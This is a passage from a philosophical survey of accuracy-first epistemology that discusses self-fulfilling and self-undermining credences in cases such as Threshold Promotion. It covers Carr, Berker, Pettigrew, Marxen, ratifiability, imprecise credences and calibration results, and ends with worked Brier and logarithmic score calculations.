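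Carr makes the same distinction for dominance. Joyce's theorem concerns what Carr calls nonconsequentialist dominance, which compares two sets of credences at every world, including worlds where the person doesn't have them. Consequentialist dominance, the kind familiar from practical decisions, compares the scores the person would get by adopting each set. With credence 1/2, the student would score 0.25 whether or not she succeeded, while with certainty she would score 0. Certainty therefore dominates 1/2 in the consequentialist sense, even though credences of 1/2 in success and 1/2 in failure are coherent and nothing dominates them in Joyce's sense. Caie had used consequentialist dominance to defend incoherent credences, but in Carr's example it rules out coherent credences that look reasonable.

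### The missing justification

Carr finds it puzzling to assign a value to a person having certain credences in a world where she doesn't have them. We can still measure how far the number 1 is from the truth value in that world, but this is a fact about a number rather than about anyone's state of mind. Carr therefore thinks that the standard rules make sense only for assessing credences as mathematical objects, and that a person who wants accurate beliefs needs a reason to care about those rules.

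The reasons philosophers have offered support the consequentialist rules instead. Greaves and Wallace described epistemic rationality as taking steps that one can reasonably expect to have good epistemic outcomes, and Hannes Leitgeb and Richard Pettigrew wrote that a person ought to approximate the truth. The student would do both by becoming certain. Joyce argued that credences are irrational if they necessarily score poorly. His argument applies at least as well to the student's credence of 1/2, which is bound to be less accurate than certainty would have been.

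Carr concludes that accuracy-first philosophers face a dilemma. If they use consequentialist rules, which have an obvious point if belief aims at accuracy, they must give up coherence and conditionalization as general requirements. If they keep those requirements, they lose the explanation that made the programme attractive. Carr prefers to keep them, since she thinks rational belief should match the world and not "mold the world so that it matches belief". Konek and Levinstein agree that belief should match the world, but claim that their state-based rules still serve accuracy in the right way. However, their account doesn't fully recover conditionalization. In the handstand case, the student's chance of success equals whatever credence she has in it, so if she moves to 0.9 she ends up in a permitted state, though conditionalization required 1/2.

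Joyce, in a 2013 talk that Carr discusses, tried to avoid the choice by evaluating acts and states separately. He drew a comparison with Newcomb's problem. If someone offers you a pill that will make you take only the opaque box, a causal decision theorist will advise you to swallow it but will still call your later choice of one box irrational. Likewise, adopting Caie's incoherent credences might be a good act that leaves a person in a bad state. Carr replies that this doesn't work for the handstand. Once the student is certain of success, nothing is wrong with that state, because it is coherent and accurate. One could object only to the change from the student's old credences, and Joyce's distinction doesn't let us both recommend and condemn that change.

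Perhaps the authority of Joyce's rule comes from logic, since it forbids only credences that do worse than some alternative in every logically possible world, while the teacher's rule about handstands is merely something the student has learned. But some credences affect the facts as a matter of logic, because a person's credences determine what is true about them. Suppose a person will adopt some credence in rain tomorrow, and let A be the proposition that this credence will be 0.7. Whatever credence in rain she adopts, she would be more accurate if she were then certain of the truth about A than if she had credence 1/2 in A. Yet Joyce's rule permits 1/2, since 1/2 is closer to the truth than 1 in worlds where A is false and closer than 0 in worlds where A is true. If she now considers A as likely as not, 1/2 even does better on the nonconsequentialist formula, with an expected inaccuracy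 of 0.25 against 0.5 for credence 1 or 0.

The standard rules also permit a person to be certain that it is raining and certain that she doesn't believe it, because these credences are coherent. Joyce himself had used the absurdity of such beliefs to argue that a rational person should expect her own credences to be the most accurate.

A defender could add a rule against credences when logic alone guarantees that adopting them would be less accurate than adopting an alternative. Carr thinks this rule would be surprisingly strong. It would forbid anyone to doubt what her own credences are, though psychology might give her good reason to. The defender would also have to explain why certainty based on logic should count when the student's certainty about the handstand does not.

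### Berker and the separateness of propositions

Carr's objection concerns how accuracy arguments treat a credence that affects its own truth. In *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, Selim Berker (2013) objects more broadly to "teleological" theories, which explain what we should believe by what promotes good epistemic results. On these theories, some things are good in themselves, such as having true beliefs and avoiding false ones. Beliefs, or ways of forming them, are ranked by how much of this good they promote, and the ranking determines which beliefs are justified.

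Utilitarianism has the same structure, and John Rawls and others objected that it ignores the separateness of persons. A person may reasonably accept an hour of pain at the dentist's to avoid a month of toothache, because the person who suffers the pain also gets the benefit. Hurting one person to spare another is much harder to justify, but a theory that only adds up pleasure and pain treats the two cases alike. Berker argues that teleological theories of belief similarly ignore the separateness of propositions. He takes no position on whether the objection succeeds in ethics, where everyone accepts that one person's interests may sometimes be sacrificed for others. But he holds that a belief's effect on the truth of one's beliefs about other matters is never relevant to whether it is justified.

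Berker's main example, from Roderick Firth and Richard Fumerton, is an atheist scientist who has concluded after much thought that God does not exist. A religious organization will fund her research only if she believes in God, and she is too bad a liar to fake it. With the money, she would discover many important truths and correct many errors. Believing in God would therefore give her one belief she now considers false and many true ones. Berker expects nearly everyone to agree that the belief would still be unjustified.

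Teleologists can reply that only a belief's present accuracy matters, or that a belief's later effects can't justify it. Either restriction gives the right answer about the scientist. Berker finds both poorly motivated, since if we should promote true beliefs, it presumably shouldn't matter when or how they come about. He also argues that neither is enough. Suppose someone knows that exactly one of three equally plausible propositions is false, but can't work out which, and goes back to believing all three. She now has two true beliefs and one false one, and the true ones outweigh the false one immediately.

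Another reply is to judge the methods people use to form beliefs. Reliabilism, the best-known theory of this type, holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that yields mostly true beliefs. Berker imagines a person who, whenever she considers whether a whole number is prime, concludes that it isn't. She would be correct for about 92% of the numbers below one million, and the percentage would approach 100 as the range grew. But her belief that 7 is not prime is plainly unjustified. A reliabilist could describe the process more narrowly, for instance as one that applies only to small numbers, but Berker thinks similar examples will arise for any description.

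*Tradeoffs, Self-Promotion, and Epistemic Teleology* describes a more attractive option for the teleologist, who can say that people should follow their evidence because doing so maximizes their chances of reaching the truth. This explains why the scientist should generally trust her evidence about God. But it helps less with beliefs that influence facts, because the yoga student and the bribed Emily know that following their evidence will make them less accurate.

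Berker's examples concern belief and disbelief, and some of them lose their force when we score credences. If a person is certain of all three propositions in his puzzle, her Brier score is 1. If she has credence 2/3 in each, she gets a better (lower) score of 2 × (1/3)² + (2/3)² = 2/3. A strictly proper score thus already discourages her from accepting a falsehood for the sake of two truths. The problem for accuracy-first epistemology comes from cases where a credence in one proposition changes the truth of others or a person's access to them.

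Berker also gives such a case, in which someone concludes that a woman loves him by pulling petals off a daisy. He is an excellent observer of his own mind, so whenever he forms a belief, he also forms many true beliefs about that belief, about how he formed it, and about those beliefs in turn. If he forms three about each belief, over three steps, he gains 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 true beliefs at the same moment as one unfounded one. We have to suppose that he would not have formed a similar number around a more sensible opinion. The problem then remains even if we score credences or count only present accuracy.

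### Pettigrew's theory and the terrible day at work

Richard Pettigrew accepts the consequentialist side of Carr's dilemma. *Accuracy and the Laws of Credence* (2015), a talk abstract from UC Irvine, lists four rules that he hopes to derive from the accuracy of credences: obey the probability axioms, conditionalize on new evidence, match the chances when you know them, and spread your credence equally over the possibilities when you have no evidence.

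In a 2016 book and a 2018 essay, Pettigrew developed a version of the theory that evaluates credences on the supposition that the person adopts them, as Marxen explains in *Epistemic Utility Theory’s Difficult Future*. Its central requirement is that credences p are rational only if no others would have lower expected inaccuracy if adopted, as calculated using p. The expected inaccuracy of q is Σ p(w‖q) · I(q, w), the formula that Konek and Levinstein reserve for acts. Pettigrew uses it because, if credences are irrational when they fail to promote accuracy, we need to know how accurate each set would be if someone had it.

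On this theory, Emily should deny that there is a child in front of her. Pettigrew accepts the verdict and explains why it seems wrong. People can't easily calculate expected accuracy, so they use a shortcut and check whether a person's credences fit her evidence. The shortcut almost always gives the right answer, but it fails in bizarre cases where credences change the facts, such as this one, where the children can read minds. According to Pettigrew, our intuition about Emily comes from applying the shortcut where it doesn't work.

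Marxen objects that beliefs influence their own truth all the time. In Marxen's example, Friedrich's records show that 40% of his days at work are terrible, because of his boss or the commute. But whenever he is certain that a day will be terrible, he becomes depressed, which makes it terrible. Optimism doesn't help him nearly as much. If he keeps the credence of 0.4 that his records support, his expected score is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. If he becomes certain that today will be terrible, it will be, and he will score 0. Pettigrew's theory therefore requires him to be certain that today will be terrible, even though his evidence supports thinking it will probably be tolerable.

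Such cases are common. A teacher who became certain that she would miss tomorrow's class would email her students to cancel it and then have no reason to go. Someone who was sure he would never use his new toothbrush again would throw it away. The problem can also involve several propositions at once. In another of Marxen's examples, a student named Sony has an even chance of doing badly in a course, but will almost certainly do badly if he is too pessimistic to prepare. The theory favours his being nearly certain that he will do badly, that his average will fall and that his parents will be upset.

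These cases are harder for Pettigrew than the handstand, where the evidence didn't clearly point to any credence, whereas Friedrich's evidence points to 0.4. A bad day at work is also an ordinary event, so it is difficult to dismiss our intuitions about it as a reaction to something fantastical. We may object to Friedrich's certainty only because it would make him miserable, but Marxen has a case without that complication. In it, a person would shout a warning across the room if she became certain that there was about to be a loud noise, and her shout would be the loud noise. Her certainty would do her no harm, but it would still be unreasonable.

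Pettigrew could reply that the shortcut is still worth using if each error reduces accuracy only slightly. That would justify relying on it in daily life, but would not show that the answer it gives about Friedrich is mistaken, which the theory requires.

Marxen also considers a different defence from Joyce, who holds that more accurate credences count against a person's own only if she could rely on them after adopting them. This rules out the bribed Emily's credences, because once she had them she would prefer to be certain of all eleven children. But if Friedrich were certain of a terrible day, the day would be terrible and he would prefer no other credence. His certainty therefore meets Joyce's condition and still counts against a credence of 0.4.

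Marxen also asks why an accuracy-first theory should ignore future accuracy. Tamara, a physicist, has strong evidence that her son has committed a horrific crime. If she believes it, despair will prevent her from writing the grant proposal that would let her answer most of her research questions. Pettigrew's formula counts only the accuracy of the credences she adopts now, so by that formula she should believe the evidence. But nobody planning for retirement would consider only the coming month, and it is unclear why someone pursuing accuracy should. If later accuracy counts too, the theory implies that Tamara should reject the evidence about her son and that Berker's scientist should believe in God.

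In Marxen's view, the trouble comes from the assumption that rational belief is a means to an end. It doesn't come from adding up accuracy over many propositions, because Friedrich's case needs only one. Changing the goal doesn't help either. If people aimed to match their evidence instead of the truth, Friedrich could still succeed by becoming certain of a terrible day, since he would then have excellent evidence for it. Konek and Levinstein try to keep the assumption that rational belief is a means to an end while ignoring the accuracy that credences bring about, on the ground that causing accuracy has no value of its own. Marxen replies that a car's market value doesn't consist in how it came to have that value, but a dealer who ignored the fact that new cars lose value once bought would be bad at acquiring valuable cars.

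### What remains of the theorem

The dominance theorem still holds as mathematics, but the critics question why a person should care about it. When her credences don't influence the facts they are about, the answer is easy, because moving from incoherent credences to a coherent set that dominates them would make her more accurate. But this gives her a reason to be coherent only in such cases, and probabilism was supposed to hold in all cases.

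A probabilist could stop looking for a benefit that explains the rule. Berker points to John Broome, who thinks rationality forbids some combinations of attitudes, such as believing both a claim and its negation, but not for the sake of anything valuable. Coherence might be the same sort of requirement. The dominance theorem would then still be true of everyone who breaks the requirement, but it would no longer explain why breaking it is irrational.

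Carr hopes for more than that, because the nonconsequentialist rules seem to agree with the principle that people should believe what their evidence supports, even in cases like the handstand. If someone could show why they agree, the theorem might help to explain what evidence requires of us. But the explanation could not be that following the rules gets us closer to the truth, since in these cases it doesn't.

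## What to believe when every credence undermines itself

Carr wants to preserve the principle that people should believe what their evidence supports, but Alice cannot follow it in Threshold Promotion. If her credence that she will get the promotion is below 1/2, her boss promotes her, and her evidence supports credence 1. If her credence is 1/2 or more, he doesn't, and her evidence supports credence 0. Philosophers disagree about whether some rational attitude must still be available to her.

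### Credences that still look best once adopted

In the theory of practical choice, Richard Jeffrey called options that don't undermine themselves "ratifiable". Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, describes a ratifiable act as one "that is optimal if chosen". Suppose someone facing Newcomb's problem has decided to take only the opaque box. She can expect to find £1 million in it, but she would get £1,000 more by taking the transparent box too, so her decision is not ratifiable. If she has instead decided to take both boxes, she expects the opaque one to be empty and would gain nothing by leaving the £1,000 behind, so that decision is ratifiable.

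Joyce applied the idea to credences in *Accuracy, Ratification, and the Scope of Epistemic Consequentialism* (2018) to explain what is wrong with epistemic bribes. Kevin Dorst, reviewing the book that contains the chapter, quotes Joyce's slogan that credences "are for using, not for choosing", meaning that they are for guiding estimates and decisions. The bribed Emily would still prefer to act as if there were a child in front of her, so Joyce calls her credence of 0 a sham. Formally, he counts credences as rational only if, supposing that the person will adopt them, no others have greater expected accuracy. Greaves's deliberational theory applies nearly the same test.

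Suppose Alice is going to adopt credence 0.3 that she will get the promotion. She will then get it, so her credence has a Brier score of 0.49, while credence 1 would score 0 given that outcome. If she is going to adopt 1/2, she won't get the promotion, so her credence scores 0.25, while credence 0 would score 0 given that outcome. For a single proposition, the ratifiable credences are exactly the fixed points, and Threshold Promotion has no fixed points. Caie's incoherent pair, 1/2 in the promotion and 1 in its negation, is not ratifiable either. Once Alice had those credences, she would know that she was not getting the promotion, and credence 0 in the promotion and 1 in its negation would look more accurate.

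Campbell-Moore thought that Alice could have credence 0.3 in her promotion and still pay almost £1 for a ticket on it. Joyce's slogan about what credences are for suggests instead that 0.3 is not really Alice's credence, because she doesn't use it. But if the credence she uses is 1, the boss will not promote her, and she should stop using it. So it is doubtful that she could have any genuine credence in the promotion while understanding her situation.

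She could escape this problem by not knowing her own credence. Someone with credence 0.7 that she will get the promotion, and credence 0.7 that her credence is below 1/2, is coherent, although she is wrong about her credence, which is above 1/2. Joyce's ratifiability condition rules this out, because an otherwise identical state that was certain of her real credence would be more accurate. Dorst considers this a fault in the condition. A person can be disposed to treat 2:1 odds on a proposition as fair without being certain that she has this disposition, and her uncertainty doesn't make the credence any less real.

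### Accepting the dilemma

Konek and Levinstein accept that Alice is irrational whatever credence she has, a situation philosophers call an epistemic dilemma. Hughes (2017), in *Dilemmic Epistemology*, argues that people sometimes face conflicting epistemic requirements and will do wrong whatever they do, and that admitting this may solve several puzzles. Alice's dilemma is unusual because no two requirements conflict while her credence stays the same. With credence 0.3 she ought to prefer 1, and with credence 0.8 she ought to prefer 0, but meeting either requirement replaces it with the other.

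Konek and Levinstein defend their verdict with a practical case called Shifty Deposits. Betsy can push button A or button B, and each pays money into her bank account. The buttons have sensors that read her preferences:

| Betsy's preference | A pays | B pays |
|---|---|---|
| She prefers A | $50 | $100 |
| She prefers B | $100 | $50 |
| She has no preference, or is indifferent | $10 | $0 |

If Betsy prefers A, she knows that B pays more, so she ought to prefer B. If she prefers B or is indifferent, she ought to prefer A. No set of preferences is therefore rational for her. Konek and Levinstein blame this on the world rather than on the theory of rationality.

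The analogy supports them about Betsy's preferences, but she can still get $100 if she is able to prefer A and push B anyway. Similarly, Alice can make the right decision about buying tickets on her promotion while her credence remains wrong. In both cases the problem lies only in the mental state that the sensor or the boss responds to. This makes the dilemma easier to live with, although that state is what a theory of rational credence is about.

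One objection to accepting the dilemma is Caie's earlier complaint that people can hardly have an obligation they cannot meet. Konek and Levinstein deny that rationality must always be achievable. Alice also gets no guidance, since credences of 1/2 and 0.99 are both irrational. According to Brian Talbot (2018), who reviewed the same book as Dorst, Pettigrew objects that Konek and Levinstein's approach produces norms nobody should care about. This objection is stronger here than in Imps, where Emily could at least satisfy the norm by believing what she saw.

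Ranking Alice's options by how much less accurate each is than the state she ought to prefer leads back to Caie's incoherent credences. Her credence settles whether she gets the promotion, so the state she ought to prefer always has an inaccuracy of 0, and the difference equals the inaccuracy of the state she is in. That inaccuracy is smallest when her credence is 1/2 in the promotion and 1 in its negation. Konek and Levinstein could avoid this result by considering only coherent credences, but they would need a reason for that restriction.

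Dorst suggests a different theory, accuracy-first evidentialism, that would make the dilemma less damaging. On this theory, people are rational if they conform to their evidence, and accuracy serves only to explain the structure of evidential support. For example, if degrees of evidential support broke the probability axioms, some alternative would be more accurate in every world, so evidence would not be the best possible guide to the truth. In Threshold Promotion, if Alice's evidence includes the fact that her credence is 0.3, it supports certainty that she will be promoted. If it includes the fact that her credence is 0.8, it supports certainty that she won't be. Both verdicts are coherent, and Alice fails to conform to her evidence only because adopting the credence it supports changes that evidence.

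Probabilism would then still hold as a claim about evidence, even though Alice can't be rational. But Dorst acknowledges that the theory isn't meant to explain why people should conform to their evidence.

### Suspending judgment

Alice might instead decline to have a precise credence. Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, recommends suspending judgment about a sentence she calls the Probabilistic Liar, which is true if and only if the person's credence in it is below 0.5. This sentence works like Annie's, so the advice should apply to Alice too.

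Suspending judgment differs from having credence 1/2. Someone with credence 1/2 that she will be promoted is as confident of it as she is that a fair coin will land heads, and more confident of it than she is that a coin with a 49% chance of heads will land heads. Someone who has suspended judgment need not make either comparison. Bowen represents suspended judgment with imprecise credences, meaning a set of credence functions instead of a single one. If some functions in the set assign the promotion a higher credence than heads and others assign it a lower one, the person determinately lacks an opinion about which is more likely. Bowen doesn't take this to mean that she has a hidden precise credence, or that it is vague what she thinks.

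If Alice suspends judgment, she has no single credence that could undermine itself, but she gives up probabilism in its usual form. Her opinions are represented by a set of functions rather than a single one, though each function in the set obeys the probability axioms. Bowen presents this as a principled weakening of the requirement of coherence.

Whether suspending judgment is stable depends on what the boss does when Alice has no single credence, which his rule doesn't cover. If he promotes her only when her credence is definitely below 1/2, a suspended Alice who knows this should be certain that she won't get the promotion. If he promotes her unless her credence is definitely 1/2 or more, she should be certain that she will. He could also toss a fair coin whenever she suspends judgment, but then she knows that her chance is 1/2 and should have credence exactly 1/2, and he doesn't promote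 her at that credence. So suspension fits her evidence only if she can't work out from it how the boss will respond to suspension, or even the chance that he will promote her. This seems to change the case rather than solve it, since the original Alice knew how the boss would respond to any credence she might have.

Bowen calls this kind of difficulty a revenge problem. The term comes from work on the liar paradox, where a proposed solution can often be used to construct a new paradox. For example, someone who says that the liar sentence is neither true nor false must then deal with the sentence "this sentence is either false or neither true nor false". In the credence version, the new proposition refers to the set of credences that represents the person's attitude. Bowen accepts that suspending judgment can't solve this version and says that the person should have an indeterminate attitude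 instead.

To represent an indeterminate attitude, Bowen uses a set of sets of credences, where each set is one permissible way of making the attitude precise. The next revenge problem refers to indeterminate attitudes, and solving it takes a further level of indeterminacy, and so on without end. Bowen (2023), in *Indeterminacy and Imprecise Credences*, keeps both types of attitude and argues that there is no single attitude people ought to take towards indeterminate propositions. Adding levels can solve each revenge problem as it arises, but Alice's boss still has to decide whether to promote her, and she can ask what he will do if her attitude is indeterminate.

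### Sets of credences that reproduce themselves

In a 2018 talk, *Imprecise probabilities and undermining scenarios*, Campbell-Moore also recommends imprecision when adopting any belief would make a person want to change her mind. Her reasoning starts from theories of truth. Saul Kripke showed how to interpret a language containing the liar sentence by leaving that sentence without a truth value, and Campbell-Moore adapts his construction to probability in two ways.

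One proposal is to assign each sentence an interval of probabilities instead of a single number. A sentence like Annie's can then have the whole interval from 0 to 1. But some probability axioms fail. In particular, the interval semantics doesn't give probability 1 to the logical truth that the liar sentence is either true or not true, whereas Caie gave up only the requirement that credences add up.

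The other version uses sets of ordinary probability functions. In Threshold Promotion, no single credence is a fixed point, but the set containing just the credences 0 and 1 is. If Alice's credence were 0, the chance of her promotion would be 1, and if her credence were 1, the chance would be 0. Applying the response function to every member of the set therefore gives the same set back. No other nonempty set is a fixed point, because the chance is always 0 or 1 and neither credence reproduces itself alone.

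This is the same fixed-point idea that worked for published election forecasts, except that a set now has to reproduce itself. *Indeterminate Truth and Credences* develops it into an account of indeterminate states that do not undermine themselves. The result is appealing in Annie's case because, if it is indeterminate whether her credence in P is 0 or 1, it is also indeterminate whether P is true, so her attitude fits P's status. Her state can also be probabilistic, in the sense that every way of making it precise is coherent.

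Alice's boss is a harder case. He will either sign the promotion letter or not, and if it is indeterminate whether Alice's credence is 0 or 1, his rule doesn't settle whether he signs. We could again specify what he does, but if Alice knew this, she would have a reason to adopt a precise credence, which would undermine itself. Campbell-Moore's proposal is therefore more convincing as an account of sentences that refer to credences than as advice for dealing with people who react to those credences.

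Accuracy itself doesn't seem to favour imprecision, so an accuracy-first philosopher needs a further argument for it. In *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences* (2017), Schoenfield argues that, given plausible constraints on measures of accuracy, accuracy-first philosophers must reject any requirement to have imprecise credences, and that even permitting them causes difficulties. In *Accuracy and Credal Imprecision* (2020), Dominik Berger and Nilanjan Das consider earlier arguments of this kind inconclusive, but prove further results that leave little hope of reconciling imprecise credences with accuracy-first epistemology.

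A graph for one proposition shows the basic difficulty. One axis gives the error of each precise credence if the proposition is true, and the other gives its error if the proposition is false. As the credence goes from 1 to 0, the points trace a falling curve from (0, 1) to (1, 0). If a measure of accuracy also assigns an imprecise state one error in each world, that state is a single point on the graph. If the point lies on or above the curve, some precise credence does at least as well in both worlds. If it lies below, the imprecise state is more accurate than some precise credence in both worlds, so the measure rules out a precise credence that seems reasonable, such as 1/2 for a fair coin.

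These comparisons hold the world fixed, so they don't by themselves decide what Alice should do when her attitude affects the outcome. But they limit how much accuracy she could gain from imprecision. With credence 1/2, her error is 0.25 whether or not she gets the promotion. Any imprecise state with a lower error in both worlds would dominate that credence. The attraction of the set containing 0 and 1 is its stability, and Campbell-Moore's supporters would have to explain why stability matters to someone whose only goal is accuracy.

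### Randomizing against an opponent

Statisticians came across Alice's predicament while studying weather forecasts. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Philip Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster must be certain that her forecasts will be calibrated in the long run, meaning, for example, that it will rain on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance. David Oakes replied in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (1985) that no deterministic forecasting method is calibrated for every possible sequence of outcomes.

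Dawid responded with a sequence that defeats any such method: it rains exactly when the forecast chance of rain is below 1/2. This is Threshold Promotion repeated every day, with the weather in place of the boss. As with Annie's sentences, the frequency stays at least 1/2 away from the forecasts. By Dawid's theorem, a coherent forecaster must give probability 0 to meeting such a sequence. That doesn't reassure Alice, because she knows she has met one.

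Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra avoided this problem in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) by letting the forecaster choose at random. In Foster's later, simpler version, the forecaster searches her record for two neighbouring forecasts, say 0.49 and 0.51, where it has rained on more than 49% of the days she forecast 0.49 and less than 51% of the days she forecast 0.51. She then picks one of the two at random, with odds that depend on the errors so far. Her forecasts become as close to calibrated as the spacing between them allows, even if an opponent who knows her method chooses the weather.

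The method works only if the opponent has to choose before seeing the result of the random draw. Otherwise he could make it rain on the 0.49 days and not on the 0.51 days. Randomizing also helps in a story philosophers discuss, in which Death has predicted whether a man will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and will be waiting for him there. If Death can predict that the man will toss a coin, but not how it will land, tossing it gives the man an even chance of survival, whereas deciding on a city would be fatal.

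Alice's boss responds to the credence she ends up with, even if she picks it at random. If she draws a credence of 0.49 that she'll be promoted, he promotes her, and if she draws 0.51, he doesn't, so she is off by 0.51 either way. Randomizing would help her only if her boss reacted to how she picks her credence instead of the credence itself, and only over many promotions, because a single credence can't be calibrated in this sense.

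Even then, it would not give her a ratifiable credence. Suppose the boss responds to her method, and she knows his rule and can work out before the draw that he will promote her. Her evidence then supports credence 1, whatever forecast she draws. A forecaster can have an excellent long-run record while ignoring conclusive evidence about each case. Foster and Vohra therefore solve a problem about public forecasts, which a forecaster can announce without believing.

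### Approaching a limit

Alice could also treat her situation as a process of revision that need not end in a final credence. Campbell-Moore's revision theory of probability does this for self-referential sentences, repeatedly revising credences in light of what the previous ones made true. If Alice always moved to the resulting chance, she would alternate between 1 and 0 forever, so Campbell-Moore also considers setting each new credence to the frequency with which the sentence has been true so far.

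In a simple version, Alice sets each new credence to the fraction of stages so far in which "Alice will get the promotion" was true. Her starting credence of 0.3 makes it true, so her next credence is 1, which makes it false. It has now been true in one of two stages, so she moves to 1/2, which makes it false again. Her credences after that are 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on, and they converge on 1/2.

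This approach keeps classical logic and ordinary probability theory, but Campbell-Moore says that it is problematic to single out any stage of the sequence as the correct one. The sequence continues even beyond infinitely many stages, and its limit of 1/2 undermines itself as much as any other credence, because Alice won't get the promotion if she stops there.

Scott Garrabrant and colleagues reached the same number by a different method in *Logical Induction* (2016), which describes an algorithm for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The algorithm treats its probabilities as prices in a market for tickets that pay £1 if a statement is true. It sets the prices so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Because traders' purchases must vary continuously with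 the prices, a fixed-point argument like those used for elections and markets shows that the algorithm can always find suitable prices.

Suppose that each day there is a new statement and a ticket that pays £1 if the statement is true. The statement is true exactly if its ticket's price that day is below 50p. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that these prices converge to 50p. If they kept returning to 45p, the statements on those days would be true, and traders could make 55p each time by buying a ticket. If they kept returning to 55p, the statements would be false, and traders could make 55p each time by selling one.

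This opportunity disappears when the price is near 1/2. A trader would like to buy at 0.499 and sell at 0.501, but the continuity condition makes her change her purchases gradually as the price changes, so she can't switch sides quickly enough to profit reliably. Without that condition, she could exploit the market, just as Dawid's example defeats a forecaster by making the weather depend on the forecast.

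The algorithm avoids Caie's conflict between coherence and self-knowledge because its estimates of its own probabilities are only approximate. When its price for the self-referential statement is close to 1/2, it also gives a probability of about 1/2 to that price being below 1/2, because the two claims are the same. If Alice reasoned this way, her credence would be very close to 1/2 and she would be unsure which side of 1/2 it was on. She would be no more accurate than before, since her error about the promotion would still be about 0.25. The theorem also concerns an infinite sequence of statements and doesn't determine how close the price must be to 1/2 on any particular day.

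Giving up exact self-knowledge seems a reasonable concession for human beings, who don't know their credences to many decimal places. A real boss couldn't detect them that exactly either, and his imprecision alone solves Alice's problem. Suppose he misreads her credence by up to 0.05 in either direction, with all errors in that range equally likely, and promotes her if his reading is below 1/2. Her chance of promotion then falls steadily from 1 at a credence of 0.45 to 0 at 0.55. At a credence of 1/2 her chance is also 1/2, so that credence is ratifiable. Some fixed point had to exist because the new response function is continuous.

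Alice would have to solve for this credence directly. If she started at 0.49 and kept moving to the resulting chance, she would go to 0.6 and then alternate between 0 and 1. Her expected error at 1/2 is 0.25, the same as with the infallible boss, but now she has no reason to prefer another credence. A fallible reader doesn't help Annie, because her sentence refers to her credence directly and nobody has to read it.

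## Whether incoherence can ever be rational

If Alice's boss can misread her confidence by up to 0.05, she has a coherent state of belief that she has no reason to abandon, with credence 1/2 in her promotion and 1/2 in its negation. But she could still be more accurate. At a credence of 0.55 she has no chance of promotion, so she can set her credence in the negation to 1. Her summed Brier score is then 0.55² = 0.3025, compared with 0.50 for the coherent pair. Finding Alice a stable coherent credence therefore doesn't answer Caie, whose argument involves three claims:

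- Incoherent credences can be the most accurate ones available to a person.
- It can be advisable to adopt them.
- A person who has them can be epistemically rational.

Caie accepts all three. Konek and Levinstein agree that Alice's incoherent credences are the most accurate available, and that someone who cared only about accuracy would have a practical reason to adopt them, but they deny that having them is epistemically rational. Joyce's comparison with a pill that makes people take one box suggests the same conclusion. Campbell-Moore accepts Caie's arithmetic but rejects his rule. Carr thinks that pursuing accuracy would require giving up coherence in such cases, and concludes that rational belief may not be a pursuit of accuracy. Phillips doubts whether the incoherent states in these examples are possible at all.

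### Incoherence without a paradox

Incoherence can improve expected accuracy even outside paradoxical cases like Threshold Promotion, where no credence matches the chance it produces. When Alice's credence in her promotion is x, the milder boss gives her a chance of 1 − x/2, so a credence of 2/3 matches the chance it produces. Suppose that she can choose her credence y in the negation separately.

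The chance that she misses the promotion is x/2, so her best choice of y is x/2. Each proposition then has an unavoidable expected error of (1 − x/2)(x/2), and her credence in the promotion adds the squared gap between x and 1 − x/2. Her expected total is

2(1 − x/2)(x/2) + (3x/2 − 1)² = 1 − 2x + 7x²/4

Her expected total inaccuracy is lowest at x = 4/7, which makes y equal to 2/7. If she has to be coherent, y is 1 − x, and both credences differ from the corresponding chances by the same amount, so the squared difference counts twice. The total is then 2 − 5x + 4x², which is lowest at x = 5/8.

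| Credences in P and not-P | Chance of promotion | Expected total inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|
| (4/7, 2/7), the best pair | 5/7 | 3/7, or about 0.429 |
| (0.625, 0.375), the best coherent pair | 0.6875 | 0.4375 |
| (2/3, 1/3), the fixed point | 2/3 | 0.444 |

Lowering her credence in promotion below 2/3 makes Alice's promotion more likely and so easier to predict, but leaves that credence slightly below the chance of promotion. If she is coherent, her credence that she won't be promoted is too high by the same amount. Incoherence lets her avoid this second error, so she can lower her credence in promotion further before the loss in accuracy outweighs the gain. The same reasoning applies to any boss for whom the best coherent credence in promotion differs from the chance it produces. Alice can improve her expected accuracy by keeping that credence and changing her credence that she won't be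 promoted to match the actual chance.

As the dominance theorem guarantees, a coherent pair, (9/14, 5/14), still dominates (4/7, 2/7), scoring better by about 0.01 whether or not Alice gets the promotion. But if she adopts the coherent pair, her chance of promotion falls, and her expected score becomes about 0.439.

Incoherence does not improve her expected accuracy in Promotion, where her chance of promotion is 1 − x. Her best y equals x, giving an expected total inaccuracy of 1 − 2x + 2x². This is lowest at x = 1/2, where y is also 1/2 and her credences are coherent. If she raises x to 0.6, the outcome becomes slightly easier to predict, which lowers the total by 0.02, but her chance drops to 0.4, and the gap of 0.2 between her credence and the chance adds 0.04. The fallible boss reacts ten times as sharply near 1/2, so in that case the reduction is larger than the increase. For a boss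 whose response is linear and passes through the fixed point at 1/2, incoherence starts to lower expected inaccuracy when the chance falls about 2.4 times as fast as the credence rises.

In Leap, Bob gets a perfect score of 0 by being certain of either outcome. Those credences are coherent, so incoherent credences can't score better.

### How much depends on the score

The logarithmic score gives the same result as the Brier score in Threshold Promotion, as do other measures that depend only on distance from the truth. With credences (1/2, 1), Alice doesn't get the promotion, so her penalty is −ln(1/2), or about 0.693, for the first credence and nothing for the second. With credences (1/2, 1/2), her total penalty is about 1.386. If her credence in P is below 1/2, she gets promoted, and the penalty for that credence alone is more than 0.693.

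The logarithmic penalties have to apply to the credences in both P and not-P. A common version penalizes only the credence in the outcome that occurs. This works for coherent forecasters because they can raise their credence in one outcome only by lowering their credence in others. An incoherent forecaster could be certain of both P and not-P and receive no penalty either way.

With the milder boss, the best pair changes slightly with the score. Under the logarithmic score it is about (0.569, 0.284), with an expected penalty of 1.240, compared with 1.259 for the best coherent pair and 1.273 for the fixed point. If inaccuracy is the plain difference between credence and truth, the best pair is (1/2, 0). So the best pair is incoherent under all three measures, though it is not the same pair under each.

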